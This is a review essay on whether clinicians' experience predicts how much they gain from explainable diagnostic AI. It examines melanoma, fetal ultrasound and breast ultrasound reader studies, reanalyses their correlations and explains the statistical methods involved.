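# Does clinician experience predict benefit from AI explanations?

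## What the question asks and how reader studies measure it

Diagnostic AI systems take a medical image or a patient's data and return a prediction, which is a suggested diagnosis or an estimate, such as "melanoma" or "28 weeks pregnant". Some systems also give an explanation, which is meant to show why the AI made that prediction. Researchers call these systems explainable AI. The explanation may be a coloured patch over part of the image, a few similar past cases, a list of clinical features or a paragraph of argument.

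Explanations have many advocates in medicine, where clinicians are responsible for the diagnosis and may want grounds for following or overruling a machine. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to interpret the output correctly. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out that this requirement rests on the assumption that explanations improve oversight. Whether they do may depend on the reader, since a first-year resident and a dermatologist with twenty years in practice bring very different knowledge to the same highlighted patch of skin. If experience predicted who benefits, a hospital could switch explanations on for some staff and off for others, or buy different ones for each group. In the co-design sessions for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI,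 one participant drew up one explanation design for experts and another for trainees.

### Three stages and two gains

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes these as studies in which clinicians (the readers) perform a task with a right answer on a set of medical images (the cases), and researchers compare how well they do with one technology and with another. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the basic scores are sensitivity, the success rate on diseased cases, and specificity, the success rate on healthy ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a reader who tosses a coin scores about 50%, however rare the disease is among the cases.

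To isolate the effect of explanations, a study needs three stages. Readers first diagnose the cases unaided, then with the AI's predictions, then with predictions and explanations together. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used this design with photographs of moles and melanomas. Nicolson and colleagues used it with ultrasound images of the fetal head, from which readers had to judge the age of the fetus. Three scores per reader yield two differences:

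- gain from AI = score with predictions − score unaided
- gain from explanations = score with predictions and explanations − score with predictions alone

When the score measures error, such as how many days an estimate is off by, the order of subtraction is reversed so that a positive gain always means improvement.

Take an invented reader who works through 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases.

| Stage | Diseased cases right | Healthy cases right | Balanced accuracy |
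|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 65% |
| With predictions | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 75% |
| With predictions and explanations | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 75% |

This reader gains 10 points from AI and none from the explanations. The explanations changed some answers, but the reader got one more diseased case right and one more healthy case wrong, which cancel out. A study with only the first and last rows would report a 10-point benefit from "explainable AI" and could not show that all of it came from the predictions. That is why *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for future trials to compare prediction alone with prediction plus explanation.

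The order of the stages can bias the second gain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns of reading-order bias, in which a reader's memory of an earlier session affects a later one. For software that marks suspicious regions on radiology images, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends at least four weeks between sessions that reuse the same cases. It also describes a crossover design, in which readers see half the cases unaided first and the other half aided first, so that any effect of the session cancels out. In the studies listed in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, the gaps range from a few hours to two months. Chanda and colleagues left at least two weeks between stages, and Nicolson and colleagues left at least 24 hours. In both studies, every reader saw the explanations last.

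With a fixed order, part of any gain from explanations may come from practice. This affects the comparison between experience levels only if practice helps some readers more than others. If repetition improves everyone's score by two points, every reader's gain rises by two points and their ranking doesn't change. If novices improve more because they are still learning the task, the study will seem to show that they benefit more from explanations, even though the extra gain came from trying the task a third time.

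### Kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the regions of an image to which the AI's output is most sensitive, but the reader has to infer which features in those regions affected the output. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. They warn that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature inside a coloured region will assume the AI used that feature, with no way of knowing whether it did.

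Explanations that use similar cases or prototypes show what the new case resembles. The system built by Nicolson and colleagues compares parts of the new scan with parts of scans from its training data. Its explanation might be, for example, that the scan looks like an earlier one of a 30-week fetus.

Explanations can name clinical features in the terms clinicians use. The melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues, for example, reports findings such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" and outlines where each one lies. The system also bases its diagnosis on these features, diagnosing melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma features.

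The newest kind of explanation is written reasoning, in which a large language model produces a prose argument for a diagnosis. It can be either the long trace of steps the model generated before answering or a short summary of that trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) treats these as separate conditions.

Researchers have tested the first three kinds on clinicians far more than written reasoning. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 82 user studies used "feature importance" explanations, which rank or highlight the inputs that influenced the output, as heat maps do.

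### Four things called "experience"

"Experienced" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that studies differed in how they separated experts from others, usually using years of experience or level of training. The word is used for at least four separate quantities.

*Years in practice* is the easiest measure of experience to ask about. Researchers often record it in ranges such as "6 to 10 years", which loses detail.

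*Frequency of doing the task* can be very different from what years of experience would suggest. A radiologist with 25 years of experience may read a few mammograms a month, while a third-year trainee on a breast rotation reads dozens a day. Nicolson and colleagues asked readers separately how many years of experience they had in fetal ultrasound and how often they scan.

*Specialty or training grade* sorts readers into groups, such as radiologists and emergency physicians, or specialists and residents. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish between formal knowledge, which comes from education, and instrumental knowledge, which comes from applied work. In their scheme, residents and specialists share formal knowledge, but only specialists have instrumental knowledge.

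*Measured skill* is how well the reader does on the test cases without help, which the unaided stage measures directly. The other three rely on proxies, though a score from a few dozen cases is still only a rough measure of skill.

The fetal ultrasound study shows that a sonographer can have ten years of scanning experience without having task expertise, meaning training or regular practice in the specific task tested. Sonographers normally establish the age of a fetus by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the result with a growth chart, but the study asked them to judge age by eye. Although they were the best-qualified people available, Nicolson and colleagues decline to call them experts at this task, "because no experts exist".

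The same word is sometimes used for two other quantities. One is how expert people believe they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses "experts" in this sense, whatever the person's credentials. The other is knowledge of AI, which *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates from knowledge of medicine, since knowing how models fail can change how much a person relies on them.

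### Moderation, correlation and uncertainty

The question is whether experience moderates the gain from explanations, meaning whether the size of the gain differs with a reader's experience. Experienced readers could score higher than novices without gaining more or less from explanations. If they scored 15 points higher at every stage, for example, both groups would gain equally, so experience would predict skill but not moderate the gain.

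Where a study has a number for each reader's experience, the usual test is a correlation between experience and gain. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fall along a straight line. With *x* for experience, *y* for gain and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

and runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks: who has the least experience, who has the next least, and so on, against the same ordering of gains. It asks only whether the two rankings agree.

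Suppose six readers have 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 31 years of experience and gain −2, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 points from explanations. Gain rises with every step up in experience, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.89 because the points do not lie on a straight line. If the reader with 31 years instead loses 3 points, Spearman drops to 0.14 and Pearson to −0.32. Pearson changes more because a reader with far more experience than the others has a large effect on the fitted line. Both correlations need to be read with caution in small studies, since one reader can change either of them this much.

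The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if experience and gain were unrelated in the wider population of clinicians. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well; if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval is usually more informative. With 28 readers, a correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.12 and an interval from about −0.08 to 0.61. This result is not significant, but it doesn't show that experience makes no difference, because the interval includes both no relation and a strong one.

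Moderation by experience means that groups with different experience gain different amounts from explanations, so a study should test the difference between their gains. Suppose novices gain 4 points from explanations (interval 1 to 7) and experts gain 3 (interval −1 to 7). Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 1 point, with an interval from roughly −4 to 6, so these results don't show that explanations help only novices.

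### What different accounts predict

The default expectation is that experience and gain have no relation. Four lines of argument predict something else.

One view is that novices gain the most from AI explanations, because explanations show them which features matter, something specialists already know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* reports that newcomers to a field prefer systems that explain its concepts to them, and *From Tool to Agent* warns that compressed output may have too little detail to guide trainees. If explanations help by teaching, experience should correlate negatively with the benefit clinicians get from them.

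The opposite view is that experts benefit more, because a reason is useful only to someone who can check it. "Pseudopods at the lesion margin" means little to a doctor who has never learned to recognise them. Chanda and colleagues built their system on the premise that clinicians benefit from explanations in familiar terms, which they can verify against the image. Experts may also have more to gain from explanations because they tend to discount even recommendations better than their own judgment, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention*. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) notes research suggesting that experts will change their minds for evidence they can verify. This view predicts a positive correlation between experience and benefit, with explanations leading experts to accept more of the correct predictions and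 reject more of the wrong ones. It fits named features much better than heat maps, which give experts less to check.

A third argument is that experts gain least because they have little room to improve. A specialist who can read the raw image does not need to be told why the AI is right, and may find the extra material a nuisance. This argument and the one about learning both predict a negative correlation between experience and benefit, so a negative result alone cannot distinguish them. If limited room to improve is the only reason, years of practice should no longer predict benefit once researchers compare readers with equal unaided scores. If explanations teach, novices should continue to do better on later cases without any AI, but a study that ends with the explanation stage cannot detect that.

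Finally, experience may matter only when the AI is wrong. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can create unwarranted trust, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* discusses as the "white box paradox". Novices may be easier to persuade because they have less confidence in their own judgment. On this account, experience is unrelated to gain when the AI is right and positively related to it when the AI is wrong, so the overall result depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose explanations raise everyone's accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right, but lower novices' accuracy by 20 points and leave experts' unchanged when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 80% of cases, novices gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 points overall and experts gain 4. If it is right on 95%, novices gain 3.75 and experts 4.75. The gap between novices and experts shrinks from 4 points to 1 even though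 the readers behave the same way in both cases, and a study that reported only overall accuracy could easily miss it.

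## Two melanoma studies that correlated experience with gain

A research group at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg has twice directly tested whether experience predicts gain from explanations. In both studies, dermatologists had to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles). In the 2024 study, more experienced dermatologists gained slightly more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.20. In the 2025 study, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.08. The two studies used closely related AI systems and many of the same dermatologists, which narrows the possible reasons for the disagreement.

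### The 2024 study

Chanda and colleagues ran their first study from July to December 2022. Of the 116 clinicians who finished it, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a nurse consultant specialising in skin cancer screening. Each clinician had to diagnose seven melanomas and seven nevi from dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs that show structures beneath the skin's surface. The researchers also repeated one image without telling the clinicians.

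In the unaided stage, readers had to justify each diagnosis by picking features from a fixed list and outlining them on the image. They then saw the same images with the AI's predictions, and later with predictions and explanations. They rated their confidence on every image from 1 to 10 and, in the two stages with AI, their trust in the AI.

Each feature named in an explanation came with an outline around the part of the lesion that had most influenced the AI in detecting it. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that heat maps obscured the lesion. The AI scored its confidence in each feature from 0 to 1, and readers saw every feature that scored above 0.7. If no feature did, they saw the highest-scoring one with a note that the evidence was weak.

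The predictions helped, but the explanations added little. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with predictions, then to 73.2% with explanations. The second increase could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). When explanations were added, 52 readers improved, 34 got worse and 30 scored the same. According to the supplement by Chanda and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 63.9% to 67.9% with explanations and specificity fell from 80.8% to 78.6%, so readers became somewhat more likely to diagnose melanoma.

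Readers could also call a lesion a nevus but still recommend excision. With excision scored as correct for melanomas and incorrect for nevi, balanced accuracy fell from 69.6% to 68.2% when readers saw the explanations. The direction of the average effect therefore depends on the scoring.

Readers also agreed with the AI slightly more often with explanations, on 79.5% of images instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this could be due to chance (the interval for the change runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points). If novices are easier to mislead, their agreement with wrong AI answers should rise more. Chanda and colleagues left this to future research, which they said should examine how experienced and inexperienced clinicians use explanations and what happens when the AI errs.

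### Dermoscopy experience and gain

The researchers asked readers how they used dermoscopy. The study's Nature Portfolio *Reporting summary*, a disclosure form published with the paper, lists the five levels of experience and the number of readers at each.

| Experience in dermoscopy | Readers |
|---|---|
| Basic education, rare use | 7 |
| Occasional use | 11 |
| Regular use | 31 |
| Regular use and education | 52 |
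| Regular scientific discussion | 15 |

Readers' experience level correlated only weakly with their gain from explanations (Spearman correlation 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.37, P = 0.03). If experience and gain both follow bell curves, the more experienced of two randomly chosen clinicians would gain more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. A hospital that switched explanations on or off by experience level would often make the wrong choice for an individual clinician.

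The P-value of 0.03 also deserves less weight than it first seems to. Chanda and colleagues write that they corrected for multiple comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each P-value by the number of tests. But a correlation of 0.20 among 116 readers gives a P-value of 0.03 before any correction, and correcting for just two tests would have raised it above 0.05.

Few of the readers were novices, and 98 of the 116 used dermoscopy regularly, because the researchers recruited through university clinics, the International Society for Dermoscopy and their own contacts. They acknowledge that this favoured people interested in research. The scale also mixes practice with academic involvement. Its lower levels describe how often someone uses dermoscopy, and its upper levels add education and scientific discussion. A reader at the top may have no more practice than one in the middle,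 but may know the research terminology better.

The seven rare users had the highest accuracy of any level with predictions alone, and the largest drop when explanations were added. Seven readers provide very little data, since one changed answer moves a reader's balanced accuracy by 6 or 7 points and the group's average by about 1. Unusually high scores also tend to fall on a repeat test anyway, because they are partly due to luck.

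Deference could also explain the pattern. The AI's balanced accuracy was 81%, so a reader who accepted every prediction would have beaten the average reader by almost nine points. The rare users may have accepted nearly every prediction until the explanations gave them reasons to second-guess the AI. The published averages can't show whether the pattern came from deference or chance.

Chanda and colleagues concluded that the most experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and that less experienced ones benefited most from plain predictions. The correlation gives some support to the claim about experienced clinicians. Supporting the claim about less experienced ones would require comparing gains from AI across experience levels, but the paper reports only that the rare users scored highest with predictions, not how much they gained. In a blog post about the study, they wrote more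 cautiously that explanations may have improved accuracy among the most experienced users, but that this group was too small for statistically sound claims.

### Was it experience or vocabulary?

The researchers think familiarity with the terms explains the pattern. Dermatologists use either descriptive terms ("thick reticular or branched lines") or metaphorical ones ("atypical pigment network") for what they see through a dermatoscope. The AI's explanations used the descriptive terms. In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' replies, the researchers state as a finding that dermatologists familiar with the descriptive terms benefited more.

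But they measured dermoscopy use, and a regular user may well have trained in the metaphorical vocabulary. Every reader also had access to a document that translated between the two vocabularies, and had worked with the list of features before seeing any explanations, so nobody first met the terms in an explanation. Unfamiliar words could still have slowed some readers down.

The researchers had the data for a more direct test, because they knew which features each reader had picked in the unaided stage and which ones the AI had detected. They could have checked whether readers whose choices matched the AI's more closely gained more. They report a similar analysis for trust, but not for accuracy. When the reader and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher where their reasons overlapped more (correlation 0.087).

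### The 2025 study

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested a revised version of the system between December 2023 and June 2024. Their main aim was to track readers' eye movements. One group of 50 or 51 (the paper gives both numbers) took part through webcams, and another 25 dermatologists wore a dedicated eye tracker on site. The accuracy analysis covers 76 readers.

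Each reader diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi with AI predictions and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions and explanations. The study therefore measures the gain from adding explanations. Readers never made diagnoses without AI, so the study can't show whether experienced readers had less room to improve.

This time the explanations raised mean balanced accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Of the readers, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The webcam group gained 3.2 points and the on-site group 2.3, although the on-site gain was not significant by itself.

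The correlation between experience and gain was −0.08 (P = 0.55) in the 61 readers analysed. The paper gives no confidence interval, but a standard approximation gives about −0.33 to 0.18. The result is compatible with a moderate advantage for novices, a small advantage for experts or no difference. Chanda and colleagues make the stronger claim that the improvement "was not correlated with their experience level".

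The paper describes its measure of experience inconsistently. In the results, it is self-reported expertise in dermoscopy, but in the discussion it is years as a dermatologist, regardless of how often the dermatologist uses dermoscopy. The experience brackets were in years, and the paper lists four: under one, one to three, five to ten, and more than ten. The gap between three and five years seems to be a slip, because the supplement to the preprint, which Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues posted in 2024 under the same title, includes the missing bracket. The last column below is the difference between the two averages.

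| Years as a dermatologist | Readers | Accuracy with predictions | Accuracy with explanations | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 | 81.8% | 83.9% | 2.1 |
| 3 to 5 | 14 | 81.3% | 83.9% | 2.6 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 2.3 |
| Over 10 | 22 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 0.4 |

Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience gained about 2 points less than the others. With 16 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by 6.25 points, so the difference is about a third of an answer per reader. The table also shows that, at least with the AI's help, dermatologists in their first few years were as accurate as those with more than ten, so years in practice look like a poor measure of skill at this task.

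### The 15 missing readers

The four brackets add up to 61 readers, so 15 of the 76 are missing from the experience test. The paper's text doesn't explain why. The table has no row for dermatologists with less than a year of experience, although the paper lists that bracket. The missing readers may include some of these dermatologists, or they may have left the question blank.

Weighting the table's rows by their numbers of readers gives an average gain of 1.6 points for the 61. If the table uses the same scores as the main result, the 15 readers left out of the experience test must have gained about 7.5 points each on average for the overall gain to be 2.8. Those 15, a fifth of all the readers, would then account for more than half of the total improvement.

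That makes the null result much harder to interpret. Including the 15 would probably make the correlation clearly negative if most of them were newcomers, and might make it positive if most were veterans. The remaining 61 may not have benefited at all, since an average gain of 1.6 points would not be significant if their gains varied as much as the full group's. A correlation between experience and gain would be hard to detect in a group that gained so little.

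### Why the results might differ

The designs differed in several ways besides the measure of experience.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in the experience test | 116 | 61 of 76 |
| Measure of experience | Dermoscopy use and involvement | Years as a dermatologist |
| Stages | Unaided, predictions, explanations | Predictions, explanations |
| Images per reader | 15 | 16 |
| AI's balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
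| Explanations shown | Every feature scoring above 0.7, or else the top one | Only the most confident |
| Extra ratings | Confidence and trust | None |
| Gain from explanations | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Correlation with experience | 0.20 | −0.08 |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that the disagreement over experience comes from how it was measured. A dermatologist can practise for 20 years and rarely use a dermatoscope, so years of practice might not predict a gain that dermoscopy use does predict.

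This is plausible, and the flat accuracy across year brackets fits it. If years predict gain only because longer-serving dermatologists use dermoscopy more, the correlation between years and gain should be about 0.20 times the correlation between years and dermoscopy use. If years and use correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation between years and gain is 0.10, well inside the interval around −0.08. But the interval also includes zero, so the 2025 result can't confirm the suggestion. The observed correlations of 0.20 and −0.08 also don't differ significantly, so there may be no difference to explain.

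The group had the data to test whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement. According to Nature Portfolio, the 116 readers in the 2024 study also gave their years as dermatologists: 3 had less than one year, 15 had one to three, 22 had three to five, 35 had five to ten and 41 had more than ten. If the choice of measure is the explanation, years should predict gain more weakly than dermoscopy use among these readers. The 2024 paper reports only the correlation with dermoscopy use, and the 2025 paper does not reanalyze the earlier data.

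Outsiders can't easily run the check because the description of the public dataset, *HAM10000 expert-annotated explanations and pseudonymized reader study data*, lists columns for each reader's diagnoses, confidence, trust and language, but none for years of experience or dermoscopy use.

The two studies could also be compared within the same people. Both papers credit readers by name, and 39 of the 81 people in the 2025 reader consortium also appear in the 2024 one. The research group probably has both measures of experience and two separate estimates of gain for these dermatologists.

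The overlap also means that roughly half of the 2025 study's named participants had already used the feature list and seen explanations of this kind. If explanations are harder to use the first time, especially for people with little dermoscopy practice, this earlier exposure could have removed experienced clinicians' advantage by 2025.

### Other differences between the designs

Chanda and colleagues offer three more reasons why the average gain was larger in 2025: readers had no ratings to fill in, the AI was more accurate and the explanations were more selective. They don't use these differences to explain the correlations, but each could affect experienced and inexperienced readers differently.

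The ratings are the least convincing of the three. In the 2024 study, readers rated confidence and trust with predictions alone and again with explanations, so subtracting one score from the other should cancel most of the burden of rating. That burden would matter only if rating while reading an explanation were too much for readers, and inexperienced readers would have to struggle more for it to affect the correlation.

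The AI's higher accuracy might matter more. If experience mainly protects readers from wrong predictions, experienced readers have less of an advantage when the AI makes fewer mistakes. The improvement from 81% to 86.5% would then weaken a positive correlation between experience and gain, but it is modest, and neither paper reports how experience related to gain on the cases the AI got wrong.

The two papers contradict each other on how the earlier system selected explanations. According to the 2025 paper, it showed all predicted explanations, including those with low confidence, which may have confused readers. But the 2024 paper's methods section describes the 0.7 threshold, under which a low-confidence feature appeared only when the AI had no more confident one to show. The earlier system therefore showed one or more mostly confident features, while the later one showed a single feature.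 A longer list might still favour experienced readers, who can quickly tell which items matter, but neither study varied the number of explanations.

The researchers also changed how the AI reached its diagnosis, but don't discuss this as a reason for the different correlations. The 2024 system derived its diagnosis from the features, so readers could check the basis for the diagnosis by checking the features. In 2025 the researchers added a separate diagnosis output so that the system could also learn from images without feature labels. This made the system more accurate, but the features no longer determined its diagnosis. If experts gain from explanations because they can verify them, they had less to verify in 2025.

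### Fewer eye fixations among experienced readers

In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists with more years in practice did make fewer fixations, which are brief pauses of the eyes on one point. In 46 readers, the correlation between years in practice and number of fixations was −0.44 with predictions alone and −0.31 with explanations. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as more efficient visual search.

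Most of the evidence comes from the dedicated eye tracker, where the correlations were −0.78 and −0.61 in 23 readers. In the webcam group they were −0.40 and 0.37, neither significant. Chanda and colleagues also report in the preprint's supplement that with outliers included, the webcam correlation is only −0.07, while the dedicated eye tracker's correlation remains −0.78.

Fixations measure how much readers look around, not whether they reach the right diagnosis. The correlation existed before readers saw any explanations, so it reflects how experienced dermatologists examine skin lesions in general. Chanda and colleagues cite a study by Dreiseitl, Pivec and Binder (2012), which involved no AI and also found that experts made fewer fixations.

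A low fixation count is ambiguous because the reader may have understood the explanation at once or ignored it, and the researchers acknowledge that eye tracking can't show why someone looked where they did. Higher counts seem to go with harder decisions. When readers saw only the AI's predictions, they averaged 19.6 fixations on images where they disagreed with the AI and 14.2 where they agreed. To connect eye movements with benefit, the researchers would have to test whether readers who spent longer on the explanations gained more accuracy from them, and they report no such test.

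## Studies with a few dozen readers or fewer

Among the smaller studies, the fetal ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether experience predicts benefit from explanations. Its ten readers were nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor training in the specialty. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and the median study also had ten clinicians.

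### Ten readers judging fetal age

At each stage, the readers estimated the age of the fetus in each of 65 head images, spread roughly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks of pregnancy. Unaided, they were off by 23.5 days on average. The AI's predictions cut the mean error to 15.7 days (P = 0.008). Adding the explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further change could easily be due to chance (P = 0.6).

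The AI compares each new scan with 65 prototypes taken from old scans, weighs the similarities and picks one of 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. Because nobody can take in 65 comparisons per image, the researchers removed the prototypes with little weight and retrained the system. After that, four prototypes covered 80% of the AI's reasoning on average. Readers saw highlighted regions of the new scan matched with similar regions of old ones, with instructions to read each pair as "this looks like that". None of the readers had used heat maps to analyse images before.

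The average improvement was small, but some individual changes were large. When explanations were added, mean error fell for six readers, by 7.1, 7.1, 5.9, 2.8, 1.1 and 0.2 days, and rose for the other four, by 0.4, 1.2, 4.4 and 4.6 days. The P-value of 0.6 comes from a test for independent groups, although the same readers took part in both stages. A paired test on the ten changes gives about 0.35, which is still far from significant.

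Nicolson and colleagues then tested whether age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI, among other factors, could account for these differences. Neither age nor experience was significantly associated with the change in error. They recorded experience in fetal ultrasound in four brackets: one reader had less than 2 years, two had 2 to 5, three had 6 to 10 and four had 10 or more. The main text gives no coefficient for experience, so it doesn't show the direction of any association.

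The paper concludes that nothing known before the explanation stage is a good predictor of who will benefit. This conclusion is too strong, because a test with ten readers would detect only a very strong relation. Years of scanning may also have been the wrong thing to measure, since none of these readers had trained to judge age by eye.

### Following the AI and finding it helpful

How closely each reader followed the AI helps explain several of the individual changes. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days, far less than the unaided readers, so following it usually reduced a reader's error. One reader's estimates fell within the AI's range on 49% of images with predictions alone and on 98% with explanations, and this reader's error fell by 7.1 days. Another reader's share dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This reader reported losing interest in the algorithm's predictions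 and no longer revealing them.

Two more readers stayed within the AI's range on every image at both stages. Explanations could not help them much, and their errors changed by about a day or less. One of the two readers who improved by 7.1 days did not fit the pattern, agreeing with the AI on only 29% of images before and 37% after.

If the AI had been worse than the readers, the same shifts towards and away from it would have turned gains into losses and losses into gains. A correlation between experience and gain in a study like this could therefore arise because experienced readers are more or less willing to defer, whether or not they understand the explanations any better. Nicolson and colleagues measured something closer to understanding by counting how often readers moved towards the AI when it was more accurate than their own unaided estimate, and didn't when it was less accurate.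 The share rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the increase was not significant (P = 0.3).

Improvement was related only to how helpful readers found the explanations. Readers who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them make their estimates had larger reductions in error (r = −0.74, P = 0.014), although with ten readers the interval around that correlation is wide. Answers to two similar questions were also significantly related to the change in error.

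But readers gave these ratings after the explanation stage, so a hospital couldn't use them to decide in advance who should see explanations. We also can't conclude that a favourable attitude caused the improvement, because how the stage went could have affected the ratings. Nicolson and colleagues think readers could tell when the explanations were helping, but the written comments only partly fit this. The reader who got worse by 4.6 days said it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimate, while one who improved by 2.8 days said the explanations had not really influenced any decisions.

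A more useful test would collect ratings after one set of cases and check whether they predict gains on the next. If they did, hospitals could let clinicians try explanations and keep the ones they found helpful. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that responses varied because the prototypes didn't match how clinicians normally reason, which is from measurements and anatomical landmarks. They think it may be better to find a format that works similarly for everyone than to tailor explanations to each user.

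### Equal accuracy is not equal gain

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had more readers and a wide range of experience. Their 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, had worked in the profession for between 1 and 31 years. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five rounds of ten images, always in this order:

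1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
4. the same, with the suspected location of the tumour
5. the same, with separate low-confidence and high-confidence areas for the location

The clinicians were right on about 74% of images when the AI gave only a diagnosis. Adding probabilities made almost no difference. Accuracy was 7.3 points lower when the AI also showed the tumour's location (P = 0.005) and 6.8 points lower at the fullest level of explanation (P = 0.009). Each drop was less than one image in ten per clinician. The result does not support the idea that more explanation improves diagnosis, though tiredness or harder images in the later rounds could have contributed to the drops because the order was fixed.

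Rezaeian and colleagues sorted the clinicians into experience brackets and found no significant difference in accuracy between the brackets (P = 0.47). They conclude that performance is independent of experience. Even if that is right, experience could still predict how much clinicians gain from explanations. For example, if novices improved from 60% to 80% when explanations were added and experts stayed at 70%, both groups would average 70% across the two rounds, even though only the novices improved. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the drop in the last two rounds was larger in some brackets than in others, which the researchers could have run because they had every clinician's years of experience and score in each round.

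Experience was related to some of the clinicians' ratings. Those with 10 to 20 years in the profession found the AI's suggestions easier to understand than the others did (P = 0.02). A second paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), seems to analyse the same 28 people but reports much stronger relations. Experience predicted how mentally demanding clinicians found the task (P = 0.0003), how important they thought AI would be in medicine (P = 0.000001) and how useful they thought it would be in their own job (P = 0.004).

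These P-values are too small. The printed statistics fit an analysis that treated 112 rows of data, four for each clinician, as if they came from 112 different people. Clinicians answered the questions about AI's importance and usefulness only once, before the experiment, so the analysis seems to have counted each answer four times. Counting each answer once would raise the P-values for those two questions to about 0.13 and 0.43, and neither would be significant. Clinicians gave a new rating of mental demand after each round with AI, but four ratings from one person still provide less information than one rating from each of four people.

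### Three junior and three senior radiologists

A breast ultrasound study from China seems to show clearly that novices benefit more. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, asked nine radiologists to judge 60 benign and 60 malignant lesions. The radiologists first worked unaided, then saw the AI's probability of cancer together with its explanation and could change their answers. Like the fetal ultrasound system, this AI compares the new case with prototypes, which here are images of biopsy-confirmed benign and malignant lesions. It also shows how much each prototype contributed to the result.

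Yan and colleagues compared three junior radiologists, who had at most two years of experience, with three seniors, who had at least ten. When choosing between benign and malignant, the juniors gained 7.5 points on average and the seniors 2.5. They conclude that the system helped juniors more, but they report no test of the difference between the groups. They also give each radiologist's exact years of experience and scores, which is rare and makes it possible to compare individuals.

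| Years of experience | Accuracy unaided | Gain from AI with explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 70.8% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 79.1% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 7.5 |
| 13 | 84.2% | 0.0 |
| 18 | 85.0% | 0.0 |

Across all nine readers, years of experience and gain have a Pearson correlation of −0.63 (P = 0.07). The correlation is similar, at −0.70, when accuracy is calculated from the readers' ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast lesion looks. But the seniors' average gain comes entirely from the radiologist with ten years of experience, who gained 7.5 points, more than two of the three juniors did. The other two seniors gained nothing.

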